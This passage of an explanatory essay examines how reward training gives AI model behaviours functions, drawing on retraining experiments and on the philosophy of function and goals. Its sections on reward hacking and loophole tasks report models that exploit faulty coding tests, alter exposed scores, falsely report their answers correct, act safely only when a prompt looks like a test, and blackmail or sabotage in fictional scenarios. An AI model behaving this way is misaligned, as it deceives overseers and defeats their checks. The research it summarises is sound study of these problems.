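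None of these patterns can show whether praise is a by-product. Suppose users like warmth rather than praise, but warm answers often contain praise. Praise would then rise with the ratings and fall without them, as in the invented result. A fifth arm could determine whether the ratings reinforce praise itself. A program deletes the praise from each answer before the ratings signal scores it, and the copy then trains on the full answer with that score. If praise still rises to 12 percent, something else in those answers was raising the ratings, and praise is a by-product. If it stays near 3 percent, the ratings were reinforcing praise. The deletions have to leave natural-sounding text, though, or the signal may score the edited answers lower for clumsiness and so punish praise.

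The alone arm shares a weakness with clinical tests, which can give a behavior a function it never had at home. It shows that the ratings can reinforce praise, but the removed arm is better evidence that they did so in the original training, provided that the retraining closely follows it. Few companies will repeat the full training of a large model five times, so most will probably use a smaller model or a shorter run. They then also need the original scores to check that praise earned high ratings in the original training.

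### Naming the reinforcer

Even a clear result leaves some doubt about how to describe the reinforcer. For example, a coding model might earn reward when its programs pass a set of tests. If every program that passes during training also satisfies the grader and would please the user who asked for it, we could say equally well that the model writes such programs because they passed tests or because they pleased users.

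A user's pleasure can't reinforce anything if it never affects the score. But we learn little more from "high scores reinforced it" than that reinforcement occurred. A useful description identifies which features of the programs earned the scores, and here there are several candidates. Developers can separate some of them by introducing a condition in which they no longer occur together.

| New condition | What it separates | What remains tied |
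|---|---|---|
| The user wants a change that an outdated test will reject, and the test still decides the score | Pleasing the user and passing the tests | Passing the tests and satisfying the grader |
| A reviewer decides the score and marks down programs that pass the tests by a trick | Passing the tests and satisfying the grader | Satisfying the grader and pleasing the user, if the user also dislikes the trick |
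| The model can alter the recorded score | Passing the tests and getting a high recorded score | A high recorded score and the reward used in training |

Developers can learn how the new contingency affects a model's behavior by training the model under the new condition. If they only test the finished model under that condition, they learn how the old habit carries over, which depends on more than the old reward.

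In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 simple agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, such as a red ring and a blue cross, and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the other pairs. Shape generally mattered more than color, even though the reward had not favored shape, since every rewarded object had both the right shape and the right color. The preference for shape probably came from the type of image-processing network used, which tends to rely on shape. The reward history therefore supports the explanation that an agent goes to an object because reaching red crosses was rewarded, but not that it does so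 because reaching crosses in general was rewarded.

Earlier training also affected what the agents learned. Agents that had first learned to reach one object often still preferred its features after training on another. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's new features.

The same ambiguity can arise when training language models. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic conversations in which the user proposed a solution and was always right. The example answers praised the user and then worked through the problem. Because agreeing with the user always meant agreeing with the truth, the data did not distinguish the two, and the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. The researchers also built a version of the data in which the user was sometimes wrong, which separates agreement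 from correctness. The model was trained by imitation rather than reward, but reward training would leave the same ambiguity if the user were right in every graded conversation.

### Models that learned to exploit coding tests

The best-known retraining experiments concern *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on some of the company's real coding tasks, whose grading had such flaws. The models learned to exploit the flaws and then misbehaved elsewhere, for instance by cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety research. The later study *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked: preventing the exploits, adding varied safety training, and changing the instructions during training.

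Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the central comparison on a smaller scale. They trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. In one condition the grading had exploitable flaws, and in another the flaws were fixed, with five runs in each. By the end of training, copies that learned the exploits used them almost every time. The researchers then scored each copy's misbehavior on ten measures, including whether it would blackmail someone or frame a colleague in a fictional scenario. Average scores for the five exploiting copies ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, and copies trained without the flaws scored lower.

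The two conditions correspond to the original and removed arms, and comparing them gives good evidence that rewarding exploits caused the wider misbehavior. It doesn't show that the misbehavior served a function. No training score depended on blackmail or on framing anyone, so in this experiment they were by-products of learning the exploits. Fixing the flaws probably also changed how often the copies earned any reward, and the experiment had no shuffled arm to test whether that mattered.

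In a third condition, Jose and Stastny kept the flaws but told the copies during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case. These copies also learned the exploits, but their wider behavior was about as good as that of copies that had never learned them. The same acts earned reward with and without the instruction, yet different habits spread, so a list of rewarded acts may not be enough to predict a model's general conduct.

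In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the spread with several open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned the exploits, but wider misbehavior appeared in only some models and runs. The average rate of misbehavior was highest when an instruction invited the model to exploit the tests, the reverse of Anthropic's result. When a reader asked about this, one of the three researchers replied that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. Jose and Stastny's result is clearer, but it comes from one model and one set of tasks.

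### Changing the instruction instead of the reward

The added instruction is an example of *inoculation prompting*, in which developers explicitly ask for an unwanted behavior during training and leave the request out afterward. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, though still often in capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change how it writes in general.

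The meaning of the instruction matters. For a model trained on insecure code, Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo instruction that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention errors in the code. It failed to prevent wider misbehavior. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong instruction reduced such misbehavior from about 7 percent of answers to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three small models, a larger reduction than placebo instructions produced.

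Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings, usually with at least five runs each. In one, they trained a model on programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. Asking for such programs during training made the model less likely to write them later, while unrelated instructions worked much worse. In four cases, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training were better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. However, results can depend heavily on wording. With the sycophancy data, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, inoculated models still rarely corrected the user's mistake, so a model that agrees with users less often may not correct them more often.

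Both papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* used supervised fine-tuning, so neither shows that a behavior had a function, but they do provide evidence about cues. The instruction may act as what behavior analysts call a discriminative stimulus, with the model learning to produce the behavior when something resembling that instruction is present. If so, the behavior should return with the cue. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts did bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that even harmless prompts, such as one about understanding the tone and context of a post, can bring it back in inoculated models.

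Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that an arbitrary prompt can keep a habit from spreading if the prompt is always present in training and absent in the test. If only one arm of a retraining experiment is trained with a special instruction, the habit may therefore appear less often in that arm's test only because the instruction is missing. Developers should test every arm both with and without the training prompts. Varying the instruction's wording across training examples also reduces the problem.

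### Four tasks with built-in loopholes

Researchers can also build a task around a known loophole, which makes it easier to identify what earned the reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses four such tasks. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the tasks for general readers.

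| Task | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| Respond to harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles | To act safely only when the style resembled a test |
| Answer questions and report whether the answers are right, with occasional audits | To report that they were right regardless |
| Write summaries scored by word overlap | To raise the overlap at the expense of quality |
| Submit code to a system that exposes the score | To alter the score |

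Models often learned these exploits without any instruction to cheat, and ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved. According to IBM Research, the models found the exploits in the first two tasks by chance, earned reward for them, and then used them more, which fits selection by consequences well.

The audit task would suit the retraining design particularly well because developers can vary the contingency gradually by changing the share of answers audited. In an invented scoring scheme, reporting a wrong answer as right earns 1 point if nobody checks it and loses 1 point if someone does, while admitting the error earns 0. If 10 percent of answers are audited, a false report earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average. If 60 percent are audited, it earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the points reinforce false reports, copies trained with few audits should make many more false reports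 than copies trained with frequent audits.

IBM Research describes the exploits as general skills that carry over to new tasks, but the paper's abstract calls the transfer "structured but limited". It also reports that, in several cases, exploits learned from reward were more persistent than the same exploits learned by imitating another model.

### Systems that would have adapted

Retraining is a way to find out what a model would have learned if its answers had had different consequences. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent in nearly the same terms, as a system that would have adapted its policy if its actions had had different effects.

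In their main example, a mouse stands on slippery ice between two squares and can try to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time and lets the mouse find this out, the probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will start trying to go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe won't change if someone widens the pipe.

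In a further check, the full procedure has the experimenter remove all effects of the mouse's choice and see whether the choice still responds to where the cheese is. If the mouse had been choosing for the sake of the cheese, its choice should no longer respond. Shuffling ratings is similar because it breaks the link between an answer and its rating. The check also helps identify by-products. If warmth earns the ratings and praise merely accompanies it, praise will rise and fall with the reward for warmth even though praise itself doesn't affect the score. Praise therefore fits the slogan, since it "would have adapted", but under the full procedure it doesn't count as a decision aimed at the ratings, provided that the researcher treats praise and warmth as separate variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes.

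Whether the criterion detects a function or a goal depends on the system it is applied to. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy's weights no longer change.

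Applied to the training process, the criterion detects something very close to a function. It shows that different consequences would have produced a different policy, which is what the removed and shuffled arms test. Kenton and colleagues call this goal-directed, and they think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. But a positive result doesn't show that the finished model represents any outcome or expects its answers to bring one about.

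To get evidence of that, a researcher has to leave the weights unchanged, give the model information that its actions now have different effects, and see whether its behavior changes. Some models do respond to such information. GPT-5-mini, for example, almost stopped declining to answer once the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit. This is closer to what the mouse does than anything retraining can show, although a model might also respond this way because earlier training had rewarded it for following scoring instructions.

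## Saying what a behavior is for without saying what the model wants

Suppose retraining has shown that a ratings signal made a model praise bad ideas more often. If the developer reports that the model "praises people in order to get good ratings", readers can't tell whether "in order to" describes a history of reinforcement or a present aim. Biologists have the same difficulty when they write that the heart beats in order to pump blood. Philosophers have worked out several accounts of what such sentences mean, and these accounts fit rewarded behavior fairly well.

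### Wright's analysis

In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that X is for Z if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z results from X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from the presence of the heart. Hearts also thump, but animals don't have hearts because of the noise, so making the noise isn't a function of the heart. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* describes this as a historical view of functions, which relies on a *consequence etiology*, a causal history in which something exists or persists because of effects that earlier instances of it had. Wright thought that either natural selection or deliberate choice could provide such a history.

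When X is a piece of behavior, the first condition has to refer to the effects of earlier instances of X. A boy hits his head today because earlier blows stopped earlier lessons, which made hitting more frequent. The break that follows today's blow comes too late to explain it, though it may help explain tomorrow's.

For a released model, the condition also has to be in the past tense. People may no longer be rating its answers, so "because praise gets high ratings" may be false even though "because praise got high ratings in training" is true.

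Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained it recently. Whales still have small remnants of the hind-leg bones that once helped their ancestors walk, but on his view the bones are no longer for walking. Similarly, if a new grader scored flattery the same as candor, flattery would still have a reinforcement history but would lose its function, even if the model went on flattering people.

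Things can also gain new functions. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it. The article argues that later training can give a language model functions beyond predicting the next word. A claim about function should therefore include a date or training stage.

The philosopher Robert Cummins rejected the historical approach and defined a part's function as what it contributes to the abilities of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. Confusingly, his method is also called "functional analysis". In Cummins's sense, praise might have the function of keeping users in a conversation even if no grader had ever rewarded it. A developer who means this can write that praise keeps users talking, and would need evidence about users rather than about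 training.

### Boorse's leaking hose

In 1976, the philosopher Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's analysis with a story about a scientist whose laser gets chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak. The scientist notices it, but breathes in the gas and passes out before repairing it. The leak is still there because it knocked out the scientist, and the scientist is unconscious because of the leak. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but nobody would say that the leak is *for* knocking out scientists.

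Justin Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) offers a way to exclude the leak. It defines a function as an activity that helped a trait reproduce or persist better than others in a population. The leak had no competitors, so it has no function. Because persistence is enough, the theory also covers things that don't reproduce, such as connections between nerve cells, some of which last while others disappear. Garson also requires that members of the population affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Otherwise, hardness would have a function in the rocks on a beach, because waves wear the soft ones away first.

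Trial-and-error learning seems to meet this requirement. When the work gets hard, the boy might hit himself, cry, throw a pencil or put his head on the desk. If only hitting himself stops the lesson, he will do it more and have less time for the other behaviors. Each blow is over in a moment, but his tendency to hit himself persists and competes with his other tendencies.

Policy-gradient training meets this condition more clearly. The probabilities of a model's possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so one kind of answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, also compares answers directly by sampling several for the same prompt and reinforcing those that score above the group's average.

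*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, to this method. The equation's selection term is based on the covariance between a trait and success, which measures how far the two go together. In the earlier example, a model did A in a tenth of its answers, and A earned 1 while B earned 0.6. The covariance between doing A and reward is

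0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.036,

which is also the growth rate that the replicator equation gave for A.

We can't distinguish a function from a by-product by the covariance alone. In the paper's simulation, reward depended on the quality of an action. A trait that merely tended to accompany quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany its absence became less common. So competition isn't enough to give a trait a function either.

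A harder case is a habit that survives because it disables the grader, much as the leak disabled the scientist. Suppose that, for one prompt, 80 percent of a model's answers contain a correct table and earn 1, and 10 percent contain a broken table and earn 0. The other 10 percent contain a broken table that crashes the grader, so the program discards them. After one step of size 1, the shares are 82.0, 8.6 and 9.4 percent. The tables that crash the grader have done better than the other broken tables, with which they compete, so crashing the grader might count as their function on Garson's account. But it isn't a function in the sense used here, because the crashes only slow the habit's decline and don't reinforce it. Had the grader read these tables and given them 0, their share would have fallen to 8.2 percent.

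*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* raises a different doubt, that historical accounts of function don't fully fit artificial systems because people engineer the selection. This is less of a problem for Wright's account, because he accepted deliberate selection. In reward training, people also usually choose the grader and the algorithm rather than the habit. If the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI chose to use did produce GPT-4o's flattery, it produced a habit that OpenAI hadn't chosen.

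### Functions and purposes

The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls functions that come from this kind of history *proper functions*, and she includes those of learned behaviors, customs and tools. She discussed the term "function" in a short 1989 paper, *An Ambiguity in the Notion "Function"*. Throughout her work, she distinguishes a behavior's proper function from the purpose of the organism that performs it. The function of the eyeblink reflex, for instance, is to keep things out of the eye. People have the reflex because it protected their ancestors' eyes, but a person who blinks at a fly need not want anything.

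An observer can't identify a behavior's proper function just by listing its effects. When a rat presses a lever, it releases a food pellet, but it also casts a shadow, and the pellet's rattle makes the rat next door salivate. Saying that the pressing is for the food means that food explains why the rat now presses the lever, while saying that the rat is *trying* to get food is a claim about what is going on inside it.

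*For a science of layered mechanisms* similarly distinguishes between the goals that regulate a person's actions from within and the functions of those actions. On this account, a behavior's effect is accidental at first and becomes its function once it helps keep the behavior going. For example, the boy's hitting began with an earache, and at first it ended the lesson only by accident.

A claim about a behavior's function doesn't rule out a want, because the function and the purpose can also be the same. According to Millikan, an explicit intention has the proper function of bringing about what the person intends. If the boy has worked out that hitting himself ends the lesson, and he does it for that reason, then escape is both the function of the hitting and his purpose.

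It is also easy to confuse the function of an AI model's behavior with the developers' purpose. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) discusses a vending machine that checks for counterfeit coins and argues that only its users' purposes can make some rejections errors and others correct. A flattering answer may likewise be an error by the developers' standards, even though it does what earned earlier answers their reward.

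"Designed to" is a poor substitute for "in order to". Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, argue that something can have a function without being designed for it. Scratching fleas is one function of a dog's paws, but Allen and Bekoff would call the paws designed for scratching only if evolution had specially adapted them to it. Design in this sense requires no designer, but most people who read that a chatbot "is designed to flatter" will assume that someone at the company wanted it to.

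### The dispute among behavior analysts

Behavior analysts seldom explain behavior by goals. According to *On Having a Goal*, this is because goals usually stand for hypothetical mental entities that are supposed to cause behavior, and behavior analysts reject such explanations. They do, however, talk about the goals of their own research and treatment programs.

Skinner willingly used the word "purpose". In 1986 he wrote that the study of operant behavior deals with purpose "precisely as the theory of evolution has dealt with another kind of purpose". This could mean that Darwin explained what purpose in nature is, or that he showed how to do without it.

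Ringen (1993), in *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences*, favors the second reading. He holds that reinforcement and natural selection are neither mechanistic nor teleological (directed at an end), and he reserves "teleological" for processes that involve a mind or a life force. In a related commentary that Dennett quotes, he writes that teleological principles let us predict how a system will respond to new circumstances. Selection, including reward training, does not ensure that we can make such predictions, because it can keep a useful variant only if one happens to occur.

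Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight, but he doesn't think this makes it different in kind from an engineer. Some engineers, he argues, are habit-bound and use whatever solution occurs to them, while others see the right one at once, and even the best sometimes miss it. He concludes that there are only better and worse approximations to a truly purposeful system. The difference may be one of degree, but developers still need to know how far a model adapts to new circumstances, and they can't learn that from a record of past rewards.

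Porpora (1980) had already criticized operant theory as weak at prediction in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, a reply to Ringen's earlier paper *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, which gave limited support to Skinner's claim about purpose. Porpora argues that operant explanations aren't teleological and can't economically predict the behavior of higher organisms. If we assume that the man with the letter wants it to arrive, we can also predict that he will ask about another mailbox or hand the letter to a neighbor. An operant explanation may need a different history for each of these actions.

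Porpora also argues that the principle of operant conditioning tacitly assumes a capacity for purposive behavior, and that once we admit this capacity, we no longer need the principle. Whatever its force against Skinner, this argument doesn't apply well to language models, because a policy-gradient program works whether or not the model can pursue anything. The complaint about prediction still applies, because a model's behavior in a new situation depends on how its network generalizes as well as on what earned reward.

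In *Teleology and teleonomy in behavior analysis*, Reese (1994) thinks "teleology" is the wrong word for explaining behavior by its history of consequences, and can mislead, because a teleological explanation places the purpose after the behavior, while the history comes before it. He also rejects "teleonomy", a term some biologists prefer, if it implies genetic programming. He still writes that the concept of purpose "can be useful if it is not reified", that is, if purpose is not treated as a thing inside the organism. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for practitioners, wrongly summarizes him as opposed to any talk of purpose.

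*Teleological behaviorism* explains behavior by its ends. Rachlin groups Skinner with the psychologists who ask how an act comes about, while Rachlin himself asks why it occurs and looks for the answer in goals outside the organism. For him, a purpose is a pattern of behavior that extends over time. A walk to the mailbox may be part of a courtship, but an observer would have to watch for months to recognize the courtship. To find out whether a model praises people for approval, an analyst would check whether it switches to jokes or agreement when those win more approval, and would rely less on the training record. Such evidence bears more directly on what the model might do next. But Rachlin equates the purpose with the pattern, whereas attributing a goal to the model also requires that it represent the outcome.

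In *Teleological Properties of Operant Behavior*, Lazzeri and colleagues (2025) apply Wright's, Millikan's and Garson's accounts of function to behavior analysis. They argue that "function" and "goal" are useful words as long as they refer to selection by consequences. On this view, "the rat presses the lever in order to get food" is acceptable if it means that food has selected lever-pressing. This reading doesn't imply that later food causes earlier pressing, and it distinguishes what pressing is for from its accidental effects. They extend the account to creative and novel behavior, whose reinforcement history is much harder to trace.

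None of these writers thinks that a future reward causes a present act, so much of their disagreement is about vocabulary. Lazzeri and colleagues seem right that the words can be given a respectable meaning. But they apply "goal" as well as "function" to selected behavior, which would be a bad habit in reports about AI models, because whether a system represents an outcome is often the question at issue.

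### A rule for wording

A developer who explains a model's habit should name the behavior, the consequence, the training stage and the evidence.

The description of the behavior should be specific enough that two raters would count the same answers as examples of it, and it should mention any prompt the habit depends on. "Praises business plans that have an obvious flaw" is better than "is sycophantic". The consequence should be something the training program used, such as a thumbs-up rating, rather than a broader idea such as approval. The training stage matters because a habit may have come from pretraining, from an earlier model's answers, or from a grader that the company has since replaced.

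The evidence determines how strong the verb can be.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A count of the model's answers | "The model praises bad ideas in 12 percent of its answers." |
| Training scores for answers to the same prompts, with and without praise | "Answers that praised bad ideas tended to get higher ratings." |
| Retraining in which praise becomes rarer once the ratings no longer depend on the answer | "The ratings made praise for bad ideas more frequent." |
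| Such retraining, and a test showing that the praise itself raised the ratings | "The model praises bad ideas because praise earned higher ratings in training." |

Only the last sentence states a function. Retraining shows only what a reward can do, so the developer also has to check that praise earned high ratings in the original training.

The following three sentences are invented, but people often write about models in this way.

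GPT-4o flattered users after an update in April 2025. OpenAI suspects that a reward signal based on users' ratings contributed, but it has published neither a comparison of scores nor a retraining experiment. This is a better description than "GPT-4o flattered people because it craved approval." The public evidence doesn't support that explanation, or even a firm claim about what function the flattery served.

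The training record supports a stronger statement than "ChatGPT talks about goblins to please its grader": "In most of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing 'goblin' or 'gremlin' above other answers to the same task. Both words became more common during training." This version leaves out the purpose implied by "to please" because the words may be a by-product of the playful style. It uses the past tense because OpenAI has removed the signal.

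We can say that the copies of Llama that Jose and Stastny trained exploit faulty tests because exploits earned reward during reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems, without saying whether any copy wanted to pass, which is a separate question. Copies trained with the flaws fixed did not learn the exploits. This claim about function is well supported because the exploits themselves passed the tests. It doesn't extend to the copies' wider misbehavior, which was a by-product.

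### What readers will hear

Many readers will take "in order to" as a claim about wanting, even if a definition follows. Biologists can use such phrases with less risk of being misread. Allen and Bekoff quote a textbook's hypothesis that gulls remove white eggshells "to protect their young", which a biologist can read as a claim about natural selection. Even so, researchers are cautious about stating functions. Allen and Bekoff mention a paper on ants whose title is a question about the function of their encounter patterns, but which never explicitly states one.

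The risk of misunderstanding is greater with a chatbot because it can write "I want to help you." For practitioners' notes, Behaviorist Book Club suggests checking whether the writer can state the history of consequences right after the goal word. This is a sensible check among colleagues, but a journalist may quote only the first half of the sentence. In anything meant for the public, it is safer to replace the goal word with the history, as in "because praise earned higher ratings in training".

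The safer wording can also mislead if readers take it to mean that the model has no goals. A developer who hasn't investigated whether it has any can add a sentence such as "We did not test whether the model expects praise to raise its ratings."

A functional explanation is largely a causal history, which is a good reason to leave out the word "purpose". The word "function" still adds something, because most causal histories don't give a behavior a function. Bad sleep may cause the boy to hit his head more, and the gas leak persists because of its own effect, but neither case involves a function. If the function of praise is to earn ratings, the model would have learned to praise people less if praise had earned lower ratings than candor. Developers can use this to identify which part of the training to change.

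Allen and Bekoff distinguish between teleological language that is essential to an explanation and teleological language that is just a convenient way to organize the facts. For reward training it seems to be just convenient, since we can describe the whole process in terms of probabilities and advantages. Philosophers such as Dretske, Shea and Butlin have considered whether some learning histories help give a system goals of its own. But the truth of "the model praises bad ideas because praise earned higher ratings in training" doesn't depend on whether the model has such goals.

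## Whether a reinforcement history can itself give a system goals

Some philosophers think that part of having a goal is having learned in the right way. If they are right, a detailed training record could show that a model has goals without further evidence.

### Dretske's bird and Shea's functions

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behavior governed by thought, and that only learning can put thought in charge. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sums up Dretske's account in three conditions that an output has to meet to be an action:

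1. Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce that kind of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with the feature.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this because the state occurs when red pellets are present. Dretske holds that the state now represents red pellets, and he is willing to call it a belief that they are there.

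In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. Moving a computer mouse is the *triggering* cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are the *structuring* causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Similarly, the sight of a pellet triggers a bird's peck, and the bird's history explains why that sight leads to pecking. If past ratings reinforced a model's praise, they are also a structuring cause, and the user's business plan is the trigger.

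A flattering model might easily meet Dretske's three conditions. It could have an internal state that occurs when a user shares a plan, and reward training could connect that state to praising the plan. But the conditions only require the state to represent the present situation. The bird has to represent the pellet in front of it, but not the meal that will follow. Having a goal requires representing an outcome, so meeting Dretske's conditions isn't enough to show that a system has one.

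The philosopher Nicholas Shea also uses learning histories to explain functions. He accepts that Wright's analysis assigns functions too broadly, as in the case of the leaking hose, and responds by listing the processes that can give a behavior a function, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both can *stabilize* a behavior, meaning that the behavior persists because of its effects, and producing those effects is then its function. In Shea's example, a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, so making the parent smile is a function of the clapping. Shea adds that a consequence can reinforce behavior in a creature that can't represent that consequence. His account therefore supports the functional explanations given so far, but it doesn't turn them into claims about goals.

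### Butlin's counterexample

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak, and his counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights. Eventually some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and leads to the output "panda". The pattern comes to produce that output because of this correlation, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has a function, but having a function doesn't make something an agent, as the heart shows.

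This relies on an intuition about AlexNet, and a defender of Dretske could accept that the classifier acts. Butlin's argument is stronger when he says what AlexNet lacks. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the system's output doesn't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a score, and its output helps determine the situation it faces next. To do well over an episode, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can score.

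Butlin illustrates this with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. After each action it moves its estimate in the direction of the *temporal-difference error*,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

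Suppose a player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or pick up a key worth nothing and then open a door worth 10 points. The discount factor γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each update corrects half of the error.

| | Estimate for taking the key | Estimate for opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| After the first game with the key | 0 | 5 |
| After the second | 2.25 | 7.5 |
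| After the third | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many | about 9 | about 10 |

In the first game, taking the key earns nothing and leads to a situation whose estimated value is still zero, so the estimate for the key stays at zero. In the second, the door already has an estimate of 5, so the error for the key is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the key's estimate rises by half of that, to 2.25. The estimate for the coin never exceeds 1. The system therefore learns to take the key because of what it can do afterward, even though the key itself earns no points.

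Butlin treats sensitivity to *instrumental value* as the mark of an agent. An agent learns to produce some of its outputs selectively, and the learning process uses information about how outputs lead to new inputs to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback over an episode. The learning and the use of this information must be part of one process. A robot whose programmers worked out its route through a maze makes useful moves, but it didn't learn to make them because they were useful.

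On this account, a system has goals if and only if it is an agent. Functions belong to features of a system, such as a set of weights that persists because of its effects, while goals belong to the whole system, because only the whole system interacts with an environment over an episode. AlexNet has no goals, although it has features with functions. DQN has both.

### Frozen systems, copies and a man from a swamp

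Butlin's account makes goals depend on history, which has some surprising results.

| System | Does it have goals? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| DQN at the start of training | Not yet | Learning doesn't yet explain what it does |
| DQN after training, with fixed weights | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| A network trained to imitate DQN's moves | No | Its own learning ignored where the moves led |
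| A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied | No | It doesn't learn |
| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces |
| An exact replica of a person, formed by chance | Not at first | It has no history of learning |

The second row covers most released AI models. Butlin rejects the kind of view Kenton and colleagues hold, that a policy generally isn't an agent once it can no longer adapt. He thinks an output is an action because of how it came about, so a system can keep acting after it has stopped learning.

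An alternative is to look for reasoning just before the output. Butlin objects that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning at that stage, even though they produce their outputs for very different reasons. His objection applies less to current language models, many of which write out long reasoning before they answer.

The third row is awkward in practice because companies often fine-tune one model on another's answers. If a coding assistant learned its skills through reinforcement learning and a smaller model learned to imitate it from transcripts, then only the coding assistant has goals on Butlin's account, even if the two respond identically to every input. Butlin accepts this implication. The usefulness of the behavior explains why the smaller model produces it only indirectly, by explaining how its training examples came about.

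Philosophers call the replica in the last row "swampman", after a thought experiment in which a perfect copy of a living adult emerges by chance from a swamp. Butlin thinks swampman isn't an agent at first. Shea similarly thinks it has no functions at first, but adds that a replica that learns from feedback would start to acquire them soon after it began to interact with the world.

### Whether present language models qualify

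In 2022, Butlin denied that models trained only to predict text are agents. During that training, a model guesses the next word and then sees the actual one, so its guesses have no effect on what it reads next. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but the model has never learned to take advantage of this. Butlin thought that a hypothetical chatbot could take actions for their instrumental value if it could predict how a user would respond, evaluate the possible conversations, and choose its words accordingly.

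He noted that developers sometimes train such models further by reinforcement learning, but he did not say whether the resulting models are agents. When a model writes one reply, a grader scores it, and the next prompt doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the task looks like the slot machines. Researchers call slot-machine tasks *bandit* problems, after "one-armed bandit". Whether the model's task is a bandit problem depends on what counts as an output.

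If the output is the whole reply, no output affects a later input, so this is a bandit problem with varying prompts. If the output is a single word, each word becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model begins half of its answers to a math problem by listing the possible cases. It gets the problem right 80 percent of the time when it starts with a list and 50 percent of the time when it answers at once. With 1 point for a right answer, the average reward is 0.65, so starting with a list has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.65 = +0.15. The list itself earns no points, but training makes it more frequent because of what the model can write after it.

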